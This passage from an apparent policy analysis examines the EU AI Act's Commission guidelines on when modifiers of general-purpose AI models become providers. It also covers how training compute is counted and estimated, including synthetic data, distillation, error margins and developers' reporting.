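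The blog post describes the resulting model as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024. The comparison is fair for mathematics and generous for most other things, but the gain in reasoning is large for so little compute. Such a change in capabilities should probably make DeepSeek the provider of the modified model under the Commission's principle, but the compute used is far below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat DeepSeek as the provider, since the threshold is only indicative, but a company reading the guidelines would have little reason to expect that.

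An external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre also left open how compute relates to significant change. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) described two ways to measure how far a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. Evaluators can test both models and compare their capabilities or their answers to individual questions, or they can use a proxy such as the compute or data used in the modification, which is faster and cheaper. The study set no threshold and recommended experiments to find out how well such proxies predict changes in behaviour. The Commission cited no such experiments when it set the threshold at a third, and wrote only that it expects a modification of this size to produce a significant change.

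### Limited duties and few modifiers

The Commission responds to worries about burden mainly by pointing out that a modifier's duties are limited. In line with recital 109, the modifier has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls these duties manageable, since companies mostly need the same records for other purposes. These limits largely answer BSA's complaint about narrow adaptations, and they also mean that the public loses little when the test misses an ordinary modification. If DeepSeek had exceeded the threshold, it would have owed a copyright policy and a training summary covering its 800,000 examples, but the open-source exemption would probably have spared it the documentation.

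The reply does not work for models with systemic risk. Anyone who modifies such a model and crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for that class. The April draft had a lower threshold at which the modifier would take on only the basic duties, but the July guidelines set only one threshold.

The European Commission justified the full duties by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that original providers can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is doubtful. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for setting limits on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon.

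The original provider may not hear about a modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not oblige modifiers to inform the provider, and recommends contracts that require them to report fine-tuning and allow audits. Such contracts are realistic for business customers but hard to enforce against someone who downloads an open model anonymously.

The Commission also replied that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and that the rule is meant for the future, when companies will use more compute to modify models. The AI Office had said much the same in April 2025, but the threshold was then a fixed amount of compute, so more modifications would meet it as companies used more. The relative threshold rises whenever original models use more compute. More modifiers will cross it only if compute for modifications grows faster than compute for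 original training, which is also growing quickly. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. To become the provider of a modified version of one of these, a company would have to use at least half as much compute as it took to train the 70-billion-parameter model above.

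### Modifications that take a model past 10^25 FLOP

The April draft had another rule for modifiers who start from a model without systemic risk. A modifier would become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the compute for the original and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and if they knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the systemic risks, because the original provider had no duty to do so.

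Microsoft asked the AI Office to remove this rule. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it pointed out that a small company could become a systemic-risk provider by making a tiny change to a model just below 10^25 FLOP. If the original used 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, any change using more than 10^22 FLOP would be enough. Microsoft also pointed out that companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay under the threshold. Both objections are reasonable. Its argument that modifiers may not know the original's compute was weaker, because the rule exempted those who could not be expected to know it. Hacker and Holweg defended the rule because it stops developers from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing a model's training among several companies.

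The July section on modifiers omits the rule, and the Commission did not explain why. Suppose the original model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a company adds 4 × 10^24. The company has used half the original's compute, so it becomes a provider under the one-third test. The Act's own presumption of systemic risk then applies because the new model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the July annex, that total includes the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds on.

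If the company adds only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total still exceeds 10^25, but the modification uses less than a third of the original model's compute, so the company is not a provider under the test. The original provider does not seem to be responsible either, because the Commission treats further development as part of the original model only if that provider does the work or has someone else do it. The Act would presume that the modified model has systemic risk, but it would be unclear whether anyone had to assess that risk.

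A modification can bring a model to 10^25 FLOP without making the modifier a provider only if the original used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a smaller model can't reach 10^25 with less than a third added. The modifier must also know or be able to estimate the original's compute. Otherwise, it becomes a provider once its modification uses 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The Commission could probably close the gap without changing the Act. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission could argue that passing 10^25 FLOP is itself a significant change in systemic risk. A simpler fix would be to restore the April rule with a minimum size for the modification, which would also address Microsoft's example of the tiny change. Designating the model as having systemic risk would not be enough, because the duties would still need a provider to carry them out.

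Holtman and Chin (2025) likewise warned that some modified models may go unregulated. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which Chin co-wrote, cites this warning and discusses the related problem that it can be unclear whether a change affects the model or only the system around it. The paper defines a contemporary AI model as trained parameters and their architecture. Under this definition, adding standing instructions or a searchable collection of documents changes only the system, however much it changes the answers users get.

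### Adding a check of the consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute test but add a second way to become a provider. They considered treating all fine-tuning as substantial unless the modifier proves through testing that the risks have not materially changed, but thought this would burden small companies too much. They instead propose that modifiers do "consequence scanning", a short, structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if the review found major new risks, even if the modification used far less than a third of the original model's compute.

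Under this test, fine-tuning on carefully selected industrial data would normally not count, but fine-tuning on hate speech would. The review would also cover changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would rarely matter, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. Neither connection would be a modification of the model under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose.

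Consequence scanning would probably catch FIZ Karlsruhe's disinformation example, and it suits models with systemic risk, whose providers have to assess and reduce risks. It suits the basic duties less well. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on news reports, after which the model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. They would make the company a provider, but a copyright policy and a training summary would do little to prevent false accusations. Consequence scanning might also miss DeepSeek's small model, which became much better at mathematics without any obvious major new risk. Every company that fine-tunes a model would have to do the review, including the many small ones that the compute test exempts. Requiring it only for modifications of models with systemic risk would avoid most of that work.

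## Which computation counts and how it is estimated

Both tests compare training compute with a threshold, so the result depends on which computation a developer counts. Besides the main training run, developers use compute to try out ideas on small models, to test the finished model, and often to generate part of the training data with another model.

### Two definitions of training compute

In an annex to the July guidelines, the European Commission gave "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it is only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", meaning compute used in the training steps that change the numbers inside the model. The provider compares this figure with 10^23 FLOP. To check whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to use cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's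 capabilities.

The wider count comes from the Act. Its systemic-risk threshold refers to the "cumulative amount of computation", which recital 111 says covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including the generation of synthetic data (training data generated by a model). The Act sets no compute figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so the Commission could choose a simpler count for that purpose. In April the AI Office also discussed cumulative compute only in connection with the systemic-risk threshold, but it did not say what a small company could leave out of the count.

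| Computation | Counts toward 10^23 FLOP | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | yes | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | no | yes, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | no | no |
| Training a larger parent model for distillation | no | no |
| Evaluations and safety tests | no | no |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | no | no |

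The Commission listed these exclusions only for cumulative compute. The entries for 10^23 FLOP follow from the narrower definition, which leaves at least one common case unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training then makes the better answers more likely. The training steps clearly count, but the Commission does not say whether writing the answers contributes "directly". Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would count this kind of computation because it depends on the current state of the model being trained. The question is becoming more important. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute on the stages after pre-training, where most reinforcement learning takes place.

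Because evaluations are excluded, a provider can test a model as much as it likes without adding to the total. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests still counts, because it changes the parameters. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* to exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the count doesn't discourage it. The exemption would rarely change whether a model crosses a threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that ordinary fine-tuning of Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and safety work is only part of that. Someone would also have to decide which work has no effect on capabilities.

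### Synthetic data

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission reasons that the developer needed all 100 to find the 10.

This rule can add a lot to the compute counted for a model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes six. If the model generating the data is as large as the one being trained, and the developer keeps one token in ten, then each token used in training requires generating ten, which takes 20 operations per parameter. Generating the data therefore takes more than three times as much compute as training on it once.

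Microsoft had asked the AI Office to drop synthetic data from the count. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it argued that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training data and that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute behind the part that does. The July rules meet this objection in part. Companies with smaller models no longer have to consider synthetic data. The Commission kept the requirement for the largest models, and it had little choice because recital 111 names synthetic data. Counting discarded samples makes the estimate easier, because a provider can add up the chip-hours it spent on generation without tracing which samples were kept. A provider that used the same pool of data for several models would still have to divide the total among them.

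The compute used to make synthetic data is harder to estimate when the data is bought from outside. The AI Office recognised in April that a provider may not know how much data the seller discarded, and proposed to accept reasonable estimates. The July annex has no separate allowance for this, only a general error margin of 30%. A buyer who doesn't know whether the seller kept every sample or one in ten could be wrong by a factor of ten. Casper and colleagues suggest using the market price of compute to estimate how much an outside supplier used, which would at least give the buyer a starting estimate.

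Developers collect training data from the web, which contains more and more text written by AI models. FIZ Karlsruhe asked whether the compute behind those models should count too. The Commission decided that public synthetic data doesn't count, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. This seems right, because developers would otherwise have to guess the origin of billions of web pages.

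The line between discarded samples and failed experiments is less clear. A developer who generates a million samples and keeps a thousand must count the compute used for all of them, but one who keeps none can treat the work as a failed experiment and count nothing. Under the Commission's principle, compute doesn't count if only the researchers learned from it. This explains the difference, but the principle will be hard to apply when researchers reuse a small part of an abandoned dataset.

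### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the parent. FIZ Karlsruhe asked whether the parent's training compute should count toward the small model's total, and gave the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, which it described as existing specifically for distillation. The April draft's counting rules didn't mention distillation, but Casper and colleagues read them as including the parent's training compute. In July the Commission decided that providers need not count it.

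Casper and colleagues argue for counting the compute used to train the parent model, because that training is essential to producing the small model. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training R1, which DeepSeek partly distilled to produce V3. They would exempt parent models that anyone can obtain for free.

Counting all of the parent model's compute would also give misleading results. If a company distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter model from its own model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the Act would presume that the small model has systemic risk, even though it would probably be far less capable than its parent. The full amount would also count toward each of a dozen small models distilled from the same parent. The case for counting the parent's compute is stronger when a company builds the parent only to train one other model,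 since the two are then in effect a single project.

The parent model's outputs are synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold unless the data is public. Erben and colleagues would count distillation when the parent supplies "soft labels" (its probabilities for all possible answers, not only its final answer), but would exclude the compute used to generate standard datasets, which other developers can reuse.

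None of this generation counts under the narrower definition, which makes the general tests even less sensitive to distillation. If that definition also applies to modifications, as seems likely, DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its small reasoning model used only about one four-thousandth of the compute that the one-third test requires, not one seven-hundredth. The Commission answered FIZ Karlsruhe's question in the July rules but didn't resolve its underlying objection that a distilled model can be much better than its own training compute suggests. In November, the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) similarly warned that distillation and specialised small models could soon make FLOP thresholds a poor proxy for risk.

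### Estimating compute from hardware

A provider can estimate its compute from the model's design, usually with the formula 6 × P × D, or from the chips it used:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, or the share of that peak speed the chips actually reached. One of the European Commission's examples is an image model with a billion parameters, whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. That is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the total is

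(7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

The 50% utilisation figure is an assumption. In April the AI Office assumed 56% for what appears to be the same model and got 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the chips ran at less than about 46% of their peak speed, the model is below the July threshold. Developers know their utilisation better than the Commission does, but an outsider working from published chip-hours has to guess it.

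The design formula is harder to apply to the many large models that are not dense, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. The AI Office's version of the formula counted only the parameters in use, while the Commission's version counts all of them but applies only to dense models. For other models, the Commission's more general rule is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. If a company instead applied the dense formula to a model that has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, it would get 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The correct figure is about 3.6 × 10^24, so the company would wrongly put the model in the systemic-risk class.

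Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and design-based estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, even when developers apply both methods properly. This is partly because chip-hours usually include all the work the chips did, whether or not it counts toward the threshold. The researchers recommended that providers report both figures and use the geometric mean, which would also help regulators spot mistakes. The Commission lets providers choose either method, or another one.

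### What a 30% margin does to the tests

In April the AI Office proposed to accept approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. In July the Commission allowed an overall error of 30% of the reported figure, provided that companies document their assumptions and uncertainties. The wider margin is more realistic, since the change in assumed utilisation alone moved the image model's estimate by more than 10%. It also meets most of another request in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, where Microsoft pointed out that there is no standard way to measure training compute and asked that companies be allowed to use robust estimates and explain how they made them.

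A 30% error in a compute estimate matters only when the estimate is near a fixed threshold. Of the Commission's eight example models, only the two estimated at 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold.

The one-third test is more sensitive because it compares two estimates. A true figure may be up to 30% above or below the reported one. If a modification really used a third of the original's compute, the reported ratio could be as low as

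⅓ × 0.7 / 1.3 ≈ 18%

or as high as

⅓ × 1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 62%.

Under the April draft, a company modifying a model had to estimate only its own compute for the basic duties, to within 5%. The July changes added a second estimate and widened the margin for each to 30%. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company could therefore add between about 2.7 trillion and 9.3 trillion tokens and estimate that it had used exactly one third of the original training compute.

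These are the worst cases, in which the two errors go in opposite directions. A modifier that knows how many tokens the original model was trained on can compare that number with its own, and most errors in the formula cancel out. The range is a bigger problem when the modifier measures its own compute from chip-hours but has to estimate the original model's compute from incomplete documentation. The Commission could narrow the range by asking modifiers to use the same method for both figures where possible.

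### Computation after training

The July rules also do not resolve FIZ Karlsruhe's objection about methods that improve a model's answers without further training. Reasoning models raise the same problem because they write out long chains of thought before they answer, so the same model can do better on a hard question if it is allowed more computation. The AI Office expressly excluded such improvements from the April count, and both July definitions cover only training.

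Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing compute thresholds, including the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, do not cover inference compute, the computation used to run a model. He argues that training compute still helps identify models that may be highly capable, but is not enough to govern what happens after training.

Adding inference compute to the training total would not fix this. Inference compute depends on how customers use the model, and the provider has to know its duties at release, before most of that use takes place. A popular but weak model would also build up a large total. It would make more sense to test models with as much inference compute as customers are likely to use, and to consider the results when deciding whether a model below a threshold should be in scope. The exceptions in the July guidelines and the Commission's power to designate models leave room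 for this.

FIZ Karlsruhe also expected companies to design models to stay under the threshold, an incentive that any fixed line creates.

### What developers report

The rules depend on companies' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the other jurisdictions it compares have an independent technical way to check reported compute or find unreported training runs. The AI Office can now demand a provider's calculations, but only if it knows which provider to ask.

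Public documentation is of limited help. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports a search of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. About a third of the three million public model pages had no model card, the document that normally describes a model. Across models, datasets and applications, only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards (0.033%) mentioned the AI Act. Most mentions were brief statements that the developer complied or that users were responsible for complying.

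The low figure suggests that few developers explain publicly whether they think the rules apply to them. Only nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. The figure does not show that developers are breaking the law, because many models on the platform are small or specialised, and a developer can publish a training summary without naming the Act.

The owner of one of the nine wrote that the model was not general-purpose because the Act's threshold "targets models trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs". Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that the Act has no such threshold. The owner treated the guidelines' indicative criterion as a legal limit, though the answer may well have been right. A small developer looking for a simple rule could easily make the same mistake.
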